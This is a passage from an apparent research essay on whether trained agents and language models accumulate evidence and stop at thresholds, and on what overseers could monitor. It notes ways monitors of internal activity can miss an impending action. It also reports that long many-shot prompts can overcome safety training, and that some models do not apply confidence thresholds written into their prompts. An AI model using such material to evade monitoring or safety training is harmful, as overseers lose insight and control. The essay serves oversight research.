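With more than two options, even the probability of the leading option is not enough to tell whether one more sample would help. In the guessing game at a noise level of 0.6, suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the hidden digit is 7. If the other 50% is all on the digit 2, one more sample raises the expected accuracy of its guess from 50% to 67%. If the other 50% is spread evenly over nine digits, one more sample can't change the guess, because 7 will still be ahead whatever comes up. A threshold on the probability of the leading option treats these two states the same, even though one more sample would help only in the first.

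The right time to stop can also depend on what the agent remembers. An agent that is 90% sure nobody uses a database should keep looking if it hasn't opened the access log, but it has no reason to continue if it has already read everything available.

Formally, a single number is always enough to determine when an agent should stop. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Time Optimal Stopping* (Bo, Huang and Wang, 2026) uses a "stopping gap", which is the reward for stopping now minus the expected reward from following the current rule. An optimal agent stops when this gap reaches zero. The gap depends on the whole state and the time, so it can reach zero because the evidence is strong, because a deadline is close, or because further samples would be useless. An overseer who could read this gap would know when the agent was about to act, but not how well informed the agent was.

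### Why the edge is usually soft

In theory, the best stopping rule is all or nothing. As *An Entropy Regularized BSDE Approach to Bermudan Options and Games* (2025) notes for a standard problem in finance, the optimal probability of stopping at each step is either 0 or 1. Agents that choose through a softmax have intermediate probabilities instead. They have a stopping hazard, which is the probability of acting at this step, given that the agent hasn't acted yet. For a choice between one action and waiting, it is

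hazard = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the estimated value of acting minus the estimated value of waiting, and β sets how strongly the agent favours the better option. With β = 50, as in the wait-action agent, the hazard is 99.3% when acting is better by 0.1 and 0.7% when it is worse by 0.1. With β = 5, the same two differences give 62% and 38%.

Even an agent with a fairly sharp threshold can act before reaching it. Suppose an agent with β = 50 spends 100 steps in states where acting is worse by 0.1. It has a 49% chance of acting during those steps, although acting is never the better option. An alarm set to go off when acting becomes the better option would therefore miss the action in about half of such runs.

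This softness comes largely from training. Developers often add an entropy bonus, a small reward for unpredictable behaviour, so that the agent keeps trying different actions. *Exploratory Optimal Stopping* (2024) shows that allowing an agent to stop at random doesn't increase the best achievable reward, so randomness is optimal only because of the bonus. As the bonus shrinks to zero, the solutions approach an optimal rule for the original problem. For a single choice, if p is the probability of acting, H(p) its entropy and T the weight of the bonus, the agent maximises pΔ + T H(p). Setting the derivative to zero gives the hazard formula above, with β = 1/T.

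A soft edge may therefore result only from how the developers trained the agent, so it doesn't show that the agent finds the evidence ambiguous. The developers can remove the softness after training by making the agent always take its most probable action, which turns the hazard back into a region with a sharp edge.

Li and colleagues found that their network's decision threshold was soft, although they cut the weight of the bonus fiftyfold during training. The same accumulated log-odds sometimes led to a choice and sometimes to another sample. The probability of taking another sample followed a bell-shaped curve, highest when the log-odds were near zero.

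A soft edge can also make a fixed boundary appear to change with time. Li and colleagues report that their network used a lower boundary in the first few steps of a trial, and they argue that this is optimal when some samples are much more informative than others. They measured the boundary at each step as the average log-odds on the trials that stopped there. But one sample could change the log-odds by at most 0.8, so every trial that stopped after one sample had log-odds of 0.8 or less. A hazard that depended only on the evidence would produce the same pattern.

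Their argument for optimality is also doubtful, because it relies on calculating only one step ahead. Their samples were independent draws from a fixed distribution, with a fixed penalty for each draw. Under those conditions, and without a deadline, the best limits on the log-odds are constant, as in Wald's test.

### Why training on outcomes does not favour a readable threshold

In reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on what the agent does. Two networks that give each action the same probability in every situation earn the same average reward, even if their internal computations differ.

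Suppose an agent acts when its accumulated evidence x reaches B. One network could hold x in a single unit, which would climb to B before every action. Another could hold x + y in one unit and y in a second, where y is an unrelated signal that swings between −10 and 10. It would then subtract the second unit from the first at the output. The two networks behave identically, but neither unit in the second network climbs to B.

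Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how large this freedom is in a network simple enough to analyse completely. The network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden activations, then multiplies those by W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because M and its inverse cancel. The hidden activations can therefore take almost any form. In one example, they chose weights that solved a classification task perfectly and made the hidden activations for the different items trace the outline of an elephant.

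They also found that robustness to noise in the weights removes this freedom, as does keeping the weights as small as possible, which fixes the hidden activations except for a rotation or reflection. Low error on new data and robustness to input noise don't remove it. Many developers penalise large weights for other reasons, so training may favour tidier solutions than the elephant. Even then, a rotation can spread the total over many units. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, might still recover the total, as it could in the example with x + y and y, but an auditor would have to locate it again in every network.

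*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical training settings learned qualitatively different solutions to the same task. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports the same for one task and one loss function, and recommends checking any claimed mechanism across several independent runs. An auditor therefore can't assume that a retrained agent still has a decision threshold, or that the threshold is in the same place as before.

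Boehm and colleagues found that constant and falling boundaries often yield about the same reward, so reward may only weakly determine which one an agent learns, even though the two produce different behavior.

Developers could instead add a term to the training objective that encourages gradual accumulation. Subaharan (2026) did this in *Dynamical Priors as a Training Objective in Reinforcement Learning* by penalising an agent when its probability of acting strayed from a smoothed running average of the signal. In one of three simulated environments, the number of times this probability crossed 50% fell from 5.4 to 1.6 per episode. However, the agent's network received only the current signal and had no memory, so it couldn't accumulate anything and must have learned a different response to each momentary value of the signal. An extra training term can therefore make an agent's outputs look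 more like accumulation without creating an accumulator inside it.

### What trained recurrent networks compute

Despite this freedom, recurrent networks trained on noisy two-option tasks often learn to add up evidence. Li and colleagues looked for the directions in which the activity of their network's 64 units varied most. Without a deadline, a single direction accounted for more than 80% of the variation, and activity along it rose almost linearly with the accumulated log-odds, even though the network was never given the log-odds of any sample. This is the best case for an overseer, since one number summarises most of the network's activity. The total was imperfect, though, because recent samples influenced the choice more than early ones.

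With a limit of ten steps, the same direction accounted for only about 45% of the variation. A second direction encoded elapsed time and accounted for nearly 40%. The network needed less evidence late in the trial, so a monitor that read only the first direction would show it stopping at different levels for no apparent reason.

In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the random-dot task from raw images. The agents could choose left, choose right or wait. Waiting had no explicit penalty, but the training algorithm gave later rewards less weight. Weakening this discount made the agents slower and more accurate.

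In about 73% of the units in the recurrent layer, activity built up faster when the motion was more coherent. Some units appeared to reach a common level before a response, in a pattern consistent with a threshold that falls over time. A decoder also detected changes of mind, which corrected more errors than they caused. These results closely resemble recordings from monkeys, but a common level in activity averaged over correct trials is no better evidence of a threshold in this network than it is in monkeys.

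Two changes to the set-up stopped agents from accumulating evidence. Agents without a recurrent layer appeared to respond to single extreme samples, like the version of the wait-action agent without a running total. Agents trained only on noiseless motion did no better on average than an ideal observer who sees a single moment of the display and gets 80.3% right. This second result may matter for practical agents, which may never learn to combine weak clues if the evidence in their training tasks is nearly always clear. They could then act on the first misleading file they read.

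The training method also affects what a network computes. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks to judge one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. Some networks learned by reinforcement, and others by supervised learning, which provides the correct output at every step. When the researchers held the stimulus constant, activity in the supervised networks almost always settled at a fixed level. Activity in the reinforcement-trained networks often settled into a persistent oscillation, especially when the evidence was weak. Drawing the starting weights from a wider random distribution made these oscillations more common.

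Each trial had fixed stages, so these networks did not choose when to respond and can't show how a network stops. They do show that a monitor waiting for activity to climb and level off could fail on a network that solves the task equally well. Kononov and colleagues did not test whether good performance required the oscillations.

### Waiting before an irreversible move

In all of these tasks, the evidence comes from outside the agent. An agent that plans also has to decide when it has thought enough, and *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied one that learned to do this. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The agent was a recurrent network with 1.29 million weights, trained by reinforcement learning.

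Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to read the agent's plan from its activations. One probe predicted the directions boxes would move, up to 50 steps ahead, with over 90% accuracy. When the researchers edited the activations to change this probe's prediction, the agent's next move changed to match about half the time. The plan became longer and more accurate as the network ran for more steps.

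The agent sometimes walked in circles before making an irreversible push, even though every step lowered its score by 0.1 points. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so it seems to have learned to give itself more time to plan. But it didn't always wait long enough. On levels where the first box could block the rest, it placed that box about four steps too early, and forcing it to wait six steps at the start prevented the mistake.

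This is closer to the behaviour an overseer cares about than any of the dot tasks, because the agent waits until it is better prepared before taking an action it can't undo. But Taufeeque and colleagues found no single quantity that ended the delay. They looked for a representation of how good each plan was, a natural candidate, and could not find one.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, that the network builds its plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase the last few moves, so that another path can take over. Whether the agent pushes now or keeps circling therefore depends on a partly built plan spread over the whole board. The researchers could read which way the agent would push a box long before it did so, but not whether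 it had finished planning.

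## Whether language models accumulate evidence

The networks that learned the random-dot task and Sokoban are far smaller than the language models inside most AI agents, and were directly rewarded for good timing. Developers train language models mainly to predict text, and then to give good answers and complete tasks. This training doesn't require a running total of evidence, so only experiments can show whether language models keep one. Researchers must first decide what counts as time and noise in a language model, since the DDM depends on both.

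### Stand-ins for time and noise

A language model processes text through a fixed series of layers, each of which adjusts the activations from the layer before. In many layers, a mechanism called attention lets the model use the activations of earlier tokens. The last layer gives every possible next token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Layers, reasoning tokens and an agent's steps could each serve as the time variable. An ordinary model runs a fixed number of layers, so it can't stop at layer 12 when its confidence is already high. At best, layers resemble the interrogation design, in which the experimenter sets the response time. A reasoning model influences how many tokens it writes before it answers, but those tokens usually add no new evidence. An agent's steps are closest to the dot task, because each search or file read can add new evidence and the agent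 can decide to stop searching.

The noise in the DDM is harder to match to something in a language model, because a network given the same input returns the same scores, apart from small rounding effects. One source of randomness is sampling, the random choice of a token according to its probability. If a model has only two options and scores answer A one unit higher than answer B, it will pick A 73% of the time. It will pick B the other 27% of the time, even though the evidence is the same every time. Sampling adds this randomness after the scores are computed, whereas noise in the DDM moves the decision variable itself. In a chain of thought, however, each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next one, so an early random choice can change everything that follows.

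In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) instead use irrelevant variation in the input. They generate many images that are equally difficult but differ in details that shouldn't matter, such as the exact position of a shape. The scores vary slightly from image to image. The random placement of the dots has the same effect in the dot task.

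### Layers and human response times

If a model's layers work like steps in time, the model might need more layers to answer questions that take people longer. Researchers can check which answer is most probable at an earlier layer by applying the model's final output step to that layer's activations, a method called the logit lens. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) applied this method to 18 language models, with 124 million to 405 billion weights, and two vision models.

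Some of their questions had a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois. At each layer, they calculated the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one. Their "time to decision" is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead, and their "change of mind" measures how strongly the log-odds favoured the wrong answer before shifting away from it. Both were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, except that change of mind did not follow this pattern in the reasoning tasks. On questions about state and country capitals, the log-odds in a model with 13 billion weights favoured the tempting city in the middle layers and the correct one later. They favoured the tempting city throughout in the smallest model and the correct one throughout in the largest.

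Hu and colleagues then tried to use measures taken across a model's layers to predict people's accuracy, response times, typing and mouse movements. In many cases, these measures improved on predictions from the model's final output alone, but in many others they explained almost nothing. Larger models were not consistently better predictors. An overseer also couldn't use time to decision as a live signal, because calculating it requires knowing the correct answer.

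A vision model gives a clearer correlation. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested people and a 24-layer network on picking the odd one out of three images, two of which showed the same object from different angles. For each trial, they found the earliest layer from which the network's features consistently identified the right image. People took about 31 milliseconds longer to respond for each additional layer, and the correlation between averages over groups of trials was 0.80. It fell to 0.16 after they controlled for the network's confidence, which suggests that most of the relationship reflects how hard the trials were. Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge that the same trials may be hard for both people and the network even if the two solve them differently. People also look back and forth between the images during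 the three or four seconds they take to respond, which the network cannot do.

### Reasoning length and human response times

Reasoning tokens seem a more natural measure of time, and models often use more of them on problems that take people longer to answer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites correlations of 0.34 to 0.89 across seven tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and formal logic, but warns that these do not establish that people and models use similar algorithms.

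Some of the agreement between models' token counts and people's response times could come from the time people take to read the question. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people's response times correlated at 0.67 with question length. After controlling for length, the number of reasoning tokens used by OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B still clearly tracked response times. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that, when addition problems were written in numerals, the same model used more tokens on those that require carrying a digit, which also take people longer. This held at low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, and raising the setting did not bring the model's pattern of token use closer to the human pattern of response times.

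The relationship is less general than these results suggest. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared models' reasoning token counts with people's response times on 50 items built around invented words. Only OpenAI's o4-mini used more reasoning tokens on the items that took people longer.

Reasoning length can also depend on the opening word, which is unrelated to the evidence. On a set of school mathematics problems, *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that chains of thought starting with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer than those starting with "To" or "First". The difference remained when the researchers forced the model to begin with a particular word. An auditor who treated tokens as decision time might conclude that the "Okay" runs had a higher boundary, even though only the opening word differed.

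A stricter test would use the effort setting. If a higher setting raised a DDM-like boundary, it should slow hard problems proportionally more than easy ones. With drift rates of 0.25 and 1, hard problems take 1.3 times as long as easy ones at a boundary of 1, but 1.9 times as long at a boundary of 2. A setting that only made the model wordier would multiply both times by the same factor. A correlation with human response times can't distinguish a higher boundary from added wordiness.

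### Counting letters one at a time

The most direct test of accumulation presents evidence piece by piece and measures how much each piece affects the decision. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) ran such a test with letters. They named two target letters, showed the model one letter per turn, and asked which target had appeared more often. A perfect solution needs only a running total that goes up by 1 for one target, down by 1 for the other, and stays the same for non-target letters. The sign of the final total gives the answer.

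In the main experiment, Xue and colleagues inserted the reply "WAIT" at every turn before the last, so the model always saw the whole sequence. It then answered either at once or after a chain of thought of up to 4,096 tokens. The standard sequence had 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. They also varied the sequence's length from 20 to 60 letters, the size of the majority, and whether it included irrelevant letters. Each of the seven models saw 200 sequences per condition.

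To find out how much each position counted, they fitted a regression to the model's scores:

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_T x_T + error

Here y is the final score for one target minus the score for the other, and xᵢ is +1, −1 or 0 depending on the letter at position i. The weight wᵢ measures how much a letter at position i shifts the final preference, and b is a constant preference for one answer. A perfect counter would weight every position equally.

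In direct answers, by contrast, the last few letters had much more weight than the rest, and the first had slightly more than those in the middle, which had very little. This weighting makes counting less accurate. A model that used only the last five letters of the standard sequence would be right about 60% of the time, while one that counted all 40 would be right every time.

Xue and colleagues measured performance by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, so lower is better. A model that splits the probability evenly between the two targets scores 0.69. Direct answers scored worse than that in all but the two easiest conditions. The models may still have been right more than half the time, because a confident wrong answer raises the score more than a confident right answer lowers it. For example, a model that is always 90% sure and right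 55% of the time scores 1.09.

The models' direct answers got worse as the sequences grew, which is even stronger evidence against accumulation. An accumulator should do better on longer sequences, because the majority letter's lead rose from 2 in 20 letters to 6 in 60. Someone who used only the last five letters would do about equally well at every length.

Thinking improved performance at every sequence length and majority size, and it made the weights nearly equal. In the chains of thought examined, the model went back through the sequence, wrote down counts and sometimes checked them, and its final answer drew partly on those counts. The improvement did not come from looking at the original letters more evenly at the end. In the four models whose attention was recorded, the final answer still drew mostly on the first and last letters.

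This is a kind of accumulation, but it happens in the model's written reasoning, after all the evidence has arrived. The number of reasoning tokens rose sharply with the number of letters and fell only slightly as the majority became clearer, whereas decision time in a DDM depends mainly on how clear the evidence is. A model that goes through a list from start to finish needs more tokens for a longer list, even if the answer is obvious halfway down.

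We can't tell from the weights why early letters count for little in direct answers. The model could have registered each early letter fully and then lost it, as a leaky accumulator does, or registered it weakly in the first place, and both would produce the same weights. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the models kept an accurate hidden count and failed to use it, since nobody checked their activations for one at each turn. Xue and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who found that a commercial model keeps a hidden count of the characters in a line to predict where the line will break. The seven models use at most 12 billion parameters per token, so the largest current models may well count letters correctly without thinking.

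### More games, more confidence

An agent that works for hours sees the results of its earlier decisions. To test whether such feedback improves direct answers, Xue and colleagues had the models play ten games of 20 letters in one conversation, without thinking. After each game, the models were told only whether their answer was right. This time they could answer early, but they did so in only about 12% of games.

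From game to game, the models became more confident, in that their choices were less random, but they gave less probability to the correct answer. The last letter also gained even more weight. In the four models with recorded attention, the share of attention on the current game's letters fell from about 4.5% in the first three games to 3.8% in the last three.

The experiment can't show whether the feedback caused the decline or the conversation had just become too long, because both changed together. Either way, the result matters for oversight because an agent whose confidence rises over a long session may be using less of the relevant evidence than it did at the start.

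### Choosing what to look at

Agents also choose which evidence to collect. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, gave people and models four buttons that lit up red or green. One lit up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player pressed one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then had to name the unusual one. A red light multiplies the odds that a button is the unusual one by 1.8 (0.9/0.5), and a green light divides them by 5 (0.5/0.1), so one green light outweighs two reds.

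They fitted a model in which choices depend on a weighted sum of these changes in log-odds. A memory parameter, β, sets the weights. When β is zero, every round counts equally, as in perfect accumulation. When β is positive, the player is forgetful, and recent rounds count most. At a β of 0.2, evidence from five rounds ago counts for 37% as much as evidence from the latest round. When β is negative, the player is stubborn, and the earliest rounds count most.

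The best performers had a β close to zero, and weaker models were often very forgetful or very stubborn. More reasoning usually moved a model closer to zero. In 15-round games, it raised the probability of GPT-5's chosen button, calculated from the evidence, from 52% to 80%. On average over eight models, more reasoning recovered 10.9 percentage points of success lost through poor use of the evidence, but only 3.0 points lost through poor choices of button. Unlike the models, people were better at choosing buttons than at drawing the final conclusion.

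Guiomar and colleagues also examined activations in the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. In one game, the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and button A after that. With high reasoning effort, the activations moved from the region associated with choosing C toward the one for A, and settled there by round 14. With low effort, they stayed near the C region to the end, as predicted from the fitted stubborn memory. This is the closest anyone has come to observing a running total inside a language model. But the result comes from one example game, and the researchers did not alter the activations to test whether they affected the choice. They also recorded the activations only at the end of each round's reasoning, so the model may have recalculated the total each round from the game history in its context.

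### Four signs of a decision variable

A model that adds up letters badly might still weigh evidence well when all of it is in view. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the difference between the scores for two answers, LD, behaves like a decision variable. Their reference model has no accumulation in it:

d = Δ + ε

Δ is the strength of the evidence, positive for one answer and negative for the other, and ε is noise. The sign of d determines the choice, and its distance from zero determines how likely the choice is to be right. If LD follows d, it should have four properties:

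- Stronger evidence for an answer makes the model more likely to choose it.
- LD rises steadily with the signed strength of the evidence.
- Among problems of equal difficulty, choices with a larger |LD| are more often right.
- As the evidence gets stronger, |LD| rises for correct choices and falls for errors.

The last property seems odd at first. When strong evidence favours the right answer, it takes unusually bad noise to produce an error, and noise that bad is usually only just enough. With noise of standard deviation 1, the reference model gives:

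| Strength of evidence | Accuracy | Average distance of d from zero, correct choices | Same, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

In the main test, the model saw two patches of visual noise side by side and had to choose the one with the higher contrast. Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, had all four properties. Kumaran and colleagues compared predictors of its accuracy by the chance that each ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen error. That chance was 86% for the true difference in contrast, 91% for |LD|, and 93% for the two combined. So the model's scores contained information about its errors beyond the difficulty of the problem. For each unit of contrast difference, |LD| rose by 8.08 on correct trials and fell by 1.11 on errors.

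The pattern also appeared when Qwen judged the sizes of circles and the roundness of shapes, and it largely held up in two of Google's Gemma models, though in one of them |LD| stayed flat on errors in the contrast task instead of falling. In a memory test, Qwen judged which of two cities had more people. It was right only 62% of the time, but |LD| still rose with the population ratio on correct answers and fell on errors. Qwen also tended to withhold its answers on the contrast task when |LD| was low, so the model seems to use this information or something close to it.

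The pattern broke down in complex visual reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues asked Qwen and Google's Gemini Flash 3 to compare numbers of objects in a scene or say whether a given object was present, and blurred the images to make the tasks harder. |LD| still predicted accuracy even after accounting for the blur. But on errors, |LD| stayed roughly flat as the images got sharper, and in one case it rose.

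Kumaran and colleagues don't count this as a failure of their theory, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so nobody knows what the right evidence scale would be. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it is less reassuring for an overseer, who will rarely know the right scale for an agent's evidence either. Deciding whether a database is still in use is much more like judging the blurred scenes than like the contrast task.

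The experiments also do not show whether LD measures the probability of being right or only the raw strength of the evidence. If it measures raw strength, the same LD will mean lower accuracy when the evidence is less reliable, as is true of the running total in a DDM. To find out, researchers would need to vary the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength.

### Examples that add up

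*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that separate pieces of text can add up on a log-odds scale. The researchers asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model whether it would say statements such as those typical of a psychopath. Before each question, they placed up to 128 examples of an assistant answering in character. The model almost never answered in character when given few examples, but nearly always did when given enough.

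They also used steering. They took the average activations on text that matched the character, subtracted the average on text that didn't, and added a multiple m of the resulting vector to the model's activations. Their equation for the log-odds of an answer in character combines both methods:

log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, b is the model's initial bias, which is negative, a is the strength of the steering vector, and γ is the strength of the examples. If α were 0, every example would add the same amount, as in Wald's test. With a positive α, each new example adds less than the one before. Steering adds a fixed amount regardless of the examples, so it works like a starting bias in the DDM.

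Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the model becomes more likely than not to answer in character:

N* = [−(b + a·m)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the switch comes at 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds moves the switch to 16 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 moves it to 64. Bigelow and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the predicted and observed switching points. Predictions were about as good for steering strengths that they had left out of the fit.

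Near the switching point, a few more examples can change the model's behaviour sharply, which explains why very long prompts sometimes overcome safety training. A smooth rise in the log-odds can produce this threshold-like change without an actual threshold. As the log-odds go from −2 to +2, the probability of the behaviour rises from 12% to 88%.

The equation fits closely, but the test was easier than counting letters. All the examples in a prompt pointed the same way, so the model never had to subtract evidence on one side from evidence on the other. The experiment also couldn't show whether the last examples counted most, as the last letters did. The equation fits averages over many prompts better than individual answers, so the smooth curve could hide sudden jumps, as it can with neurons. Steering worked only in one or a few layers and over a limited range of strengths, and it had no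 clear effect in one other small model.

### Why a graded signal is not an accumulator

The results on confidence and on letters seem to disagree because they concern different abilities. In the contrast task, the model receives the whole image at once and answers immediately. LD measures only the evidence at that moment, since there is no earlier evidence to include. A model could have all four properties that Kumaran and colleagues tested without adding one piece of evidence to another.

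Those properties count against the simplest kind of threshold. If a model answered as soon as LD reached a fixed level, LD would be about the same size at every answer, like X in the DDM, and could not distinguish correct answers from errors on equally difficult problems. LD varies from trial to trial because the experimenters decided when the model had to answer. They did this for Gemini Flash 3 too, cutting off its chain of thought at 90% of its length because LD stops being informative once the model has written its answer.

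Bigelow and colleagues varied the amount of evidence, and the log-odds grew with it. But a language model can attend to earlier text, whereas a person watching dots cannot look back at those that have disappeared. The same curve would appear whether the model updated a total after every example or kept no total and weighed all the examples together when asked. In the second case, a monitor watching for a total to build up would detect nothing until the model had to answer.

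Experimenters could separate these two possibilities in the letter task. They could train a probe to read the count from the activations at each turn, as Xue and colleagues suggest. They could also block the final answer from attending to anything before the latest turn. The model should then answer about as well as before if that turn contains an up-to-date count, but do little better than guessing if it works out the count only at the end. Changing the counts written in a chain of thought, but not the letters, would show whether the answer depends on those written counts.

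If a language model keeps a running total of evidence, current research suggests that the total is most likely to be in its written reasoning. An overseer could then read it without a probe, provided that the model's answer follows from what it has written. But the total often wouldn't exist until the model started to write, even if the agent had been collecting evidence for an hour.

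## Whether language models stop at a threshold

A drift-diffusion model needs both a running total of evidence and a rule for stopping, and a language model could have one without the other. Experiments on stopping seem to conflict. When a model must either answer a question or decline, it chooses much as if it were comparing its confidence with a threshold. But a model working as an agent that must decide whether to keep searching often continues until its budget runs out, even though it recognises that the search tool has stopped working.

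### A threshold for declining to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied in four phases how models choose between answering and abstaining. They used 1,000 factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, each with one correct option and three wrong ones. Dharshan Kumaran also led the earlier work on answer scores as a decision variable.

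In Phase 1 the model had to pick one of the four options, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice. The raw probabilities were overconfident, so the researchers used 1,000 other questions to rescale them to roughly match the model's accuracy. In a separate request, they showed the model its own answer and asked how likely that answer was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They call this rating verbal confidence.

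Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a logistic model to the choices:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β_C·C + β_D·D)))

C is the rescaled confidence from Phase 1. The model had no option to abstain when the researchers measured it, so the decision to abstain can't have influenced it. D is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly, so a higher D means an easier question. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the expression in the exponent is zero, which happens at

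C* = −(β₀ + β_D·D) / β_C.

The fitted values for Google's Gemma 3, which has 27 billion weights, were β₀ = 2.692, β_D = −0.837 and β_C = −5.575, and the average D was 0.66. The numerator is then 2.692 − 0.552 = 2.14, and dividing it by 5.575 gives 0.384, so Gemma's implicit threshold is a confidence of 38.4%. The last column of the table covers Phase 4.

| Model | Correct when forced to answer | Abstained when allowed | Implicit threshold | Weight on own confidence |
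|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek, 671 billion weights | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74.2% | 1.05 |
| Qwen, 80 billion | 65.8% | 43.8% | 67.5% | 1.49 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 0.66 |

The researchers also tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. A model would abstain this rarely if it had a very low threshold or if it ignored the option to abstain.

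The thresholds are soft, meaning that the probability of abstaining rises gradually as confidence falls. For a question of average difficulty, Gemma's fitted probability of abstaining is 15% at a confidence of 70% and 34% at a confidence of 50%. Confidence is the probability of the most probable of four options, so it can't fall below 25%. At that minimum all four options are equally probable, yet the fitted probability of abstaining is only 68%, so Gemma would answer almost a third of such questions.

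A logistic fit also produces an indifference point for any choice that gets steadily less likely as confidence rises, even if the model never compares its confidence with a threshold. In the terms used for trained agents, the fit describes a region with a soft edge, which many mechanisms could produce. Kumaran and colleagues make no claim about how the network implements the decision.

There is good evidence that confidence matters more than the obvious alternatives. In GPT-4o, its effect on abstention was about ten times that of question difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text, or any single feature of the question's wording. But confidence left much of the variation in abstention unexplained. Adding verbal confidence improved the predictions of abstention for all four models, even though it was worse than the rescaled probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.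 In Gemma, a probe on the activations just before the Phase 1 answer predicted later abstention well beyond what the two confidence measures explained, and nobody yet knows what the extra information is.

The estimated threshold also depends on which other variables are in the regression. The published threshold for GPT-4o is 77%, but a regression on confidence alone, with an intercept of 2.746 and a slope of −4.871, gives an indifference point of 56%. An auditor comparing two models would have to fit the same equation to both.

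### Steering the model toward answering

Phase 3 tested whether changing the model's internal state would change how often it abstained. The researchers used Gemma because they needed access to activations. They selected 25 questions on which Gemma's confidence in its best answer was far above its confidence in abstaining, and 25 on which the gap was small. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly. They made a steering vector from the difference in activations between the two groups, then added or subtracted it at one layer while Gemma worked through 500 other questions.

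Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28% of the questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7%. Abstaining more improved accuracy only slightly, from 54% of answered questions when Gemma answered 93% of them to 59% when it answered a third.

Steering could have worked by changing the model's confidence or the rule that turns confidence into a choice. Kumaran and colleagues separated the two with mediation analysis, which multiplies the effect of steering on an intermediate quantity by the effect of that quantity on the outcome. Each unit of steering shifted confidence from abstaining toward the real options by 0.107, and each unit of that shift changed the log-odds of abstaining by −5.15. The shift in confidence therefore accounted for −0.55, or 67% of the total effect of −0.82. A change in the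 rule accounted for another 26%.

This division is less informative than it looks, because the analysis measures the shift in confidence partly by the probability of the abstention option. Gemma always gave the most probable option, so the gap between its best answer and abstaining determined its response, and a shift in that gap was almost certain to account for most of the effect. The steering vector also came from this gap. The experiment shows convincingly that a direction in Gemma's activations controls how readily Gemma answers, but it is less certain that the direction represents confidence about the facts.

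### When the prompt sets the threshold

In Phase 4, the researchers told each model to silently estimate its chance of being right, from 0 to 100, and to answer only if the estimate was above a stated threshold T. They varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. All four models abstained more as T rose, but most didn't apply T as written.

If a model followed the instruction exactly, one extra point of confidence would offset one extra point of T. The last column of the table above gives the fitted offset, which is close to 1 only for DeepSeek. GPT-4o was indifferent between answering and abstaining at about

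T = 1.80 C − 97.6,

with C in percent. At a confidence of 80%, this gives T = 46. So when its instructions were to answer if more than 46% sure, GPT-4o abstained about half the time on questions where its confidence was 80%.

With the instruction worded as it was for the other models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until T reached 80. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of it and chose the one that made Gemma abstain every time at T = 100. An operator who writes a confidence threshold into an agent's prompt can't assume that the agent will apply that threshold, or any threshold at all.

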